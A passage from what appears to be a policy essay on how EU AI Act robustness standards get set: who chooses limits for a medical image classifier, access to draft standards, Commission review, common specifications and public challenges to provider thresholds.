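The robustness standard is still a draft, so the ruling does not give the public a right to see it. Patients' groups will be able to comment through a national standards body during the public enquiry, but they may not learn who proposed a limit on the average drop, or whether anyone argued for a worst-group limit. Their right to a free copy would begin only when the limit took legal effect. Changing the limit would then require a formal objection from a member state or the European Parliament, or a new edition from the committee. If the standard refers to an ISO/IEC document for the test, readers may still have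 to buy that document to understand the limit.

The Commission's proposed reform of standard-setting would improve both kinds of access. The Brussels Times reports that it would create repositories of free copies of standards developed under EU law. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a summary from a Greek open-technology organisation, adds that standards bodies would have to publish a list of everyone involved in developing each standard. But the list would not necessarily reveal consultants' clients.

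Free copies would also reduce the standards bodies' income. Orgalim, an industry association, wants a "financially viable" solution to the problem of access. If the bodies made up the loss by charging participants more, fewer unions and patients' groups could afford to take part, so the EU would probably need to cover the loss.

### The case for industry-led drafting

The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Such expertise helps a committee judge what is feasible. An engineer who has tested many classifiers might know that no existing product could meet a worst-group limit of 2 points, or that every product would meet a limit of 30. Without that knowledge, a committee could easily set a limit that excluded every useful product or none.

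Defenders also say that experts can write and revise a standard faster than legislators can pass a law. The AI Act's standards offer little evidence for this. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* called them "long-overdue" after a meeting in November 2025, and the robustness standard is still unfinished a year later.

The Commission's review before citation is a better safeguard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials checked all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that industry already uses, as a way to meet the Act's quality-management requirements, partly because the standard defines "risk" differently from the Act.

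Commission officials may find it harder to refuse a limit that is clear but too lenient. Their checklist includes whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. A maximum average drop of 3 points would do well on both, yet it would admit Model A, which misses 30 of the 100 patients with chronic lung disease. The Commission also plans to assess the level of protection, so it could reject the limit as too lenient. But it says it may not interfere in technical content once a standard meets its legal objectives, and an "appropriate level" gives officials little to measure a limit against. If they did refuse, they would be making the value judgement themselves, after the experts had finished.

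### Who else could set the limit?

Legislators could set limits directly, as they do for exhaust emissions. Voters can remove them from office, and they are used to weighing one group's interests against another's. But they could not sensibly choose a number for every use of AI, and the emissions limits achieved little while the test was poor. More practically, they could set only the form of the limit. For example, a law could require a minimum result for each patient group large enough to measure and let medical regulators choose the figure.

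Common specifications would give the decision to the Commission. In February 2026 it was not planning any for the AI Act, but it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), recommends using them only in exceptional cases and wants clearer safeguards for openness in drafting them. Without such safeguards, a common specification could be as closed to outsiders as the committee's drafts are now.

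The provider could also set its own threshold and let others challenge it. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 already has suppliers set a threshold and justify it in writing. A European standard could also require them to publish the threshold, their reasons and the results for each group, and regulators could have the power to reject the threshold. Model A's provider would then have to defend its 70% in public. The standard would need firm rules on how to justify a threshold, or the Commission might conclude that it left too much room for arbitrary choices.

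Some evidence suggests that outside challenges can work. Napolitano describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a large gender gap in who saw job advertisements on Facebook. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm delivered them in a discriminatory way, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion. Both bodies could apply existing discrimination law, whereas someone challenging a robustness limit could rely only on the Act's phrase "appropriate level". Global Witness also gathered its evidence from outside the company. But few patients' groups could run a commercial classifier on 1,000 X-rays, so a right to challenge its limit would help them little unless the provider or an independent laboratory had to publish the results for each group of patients.
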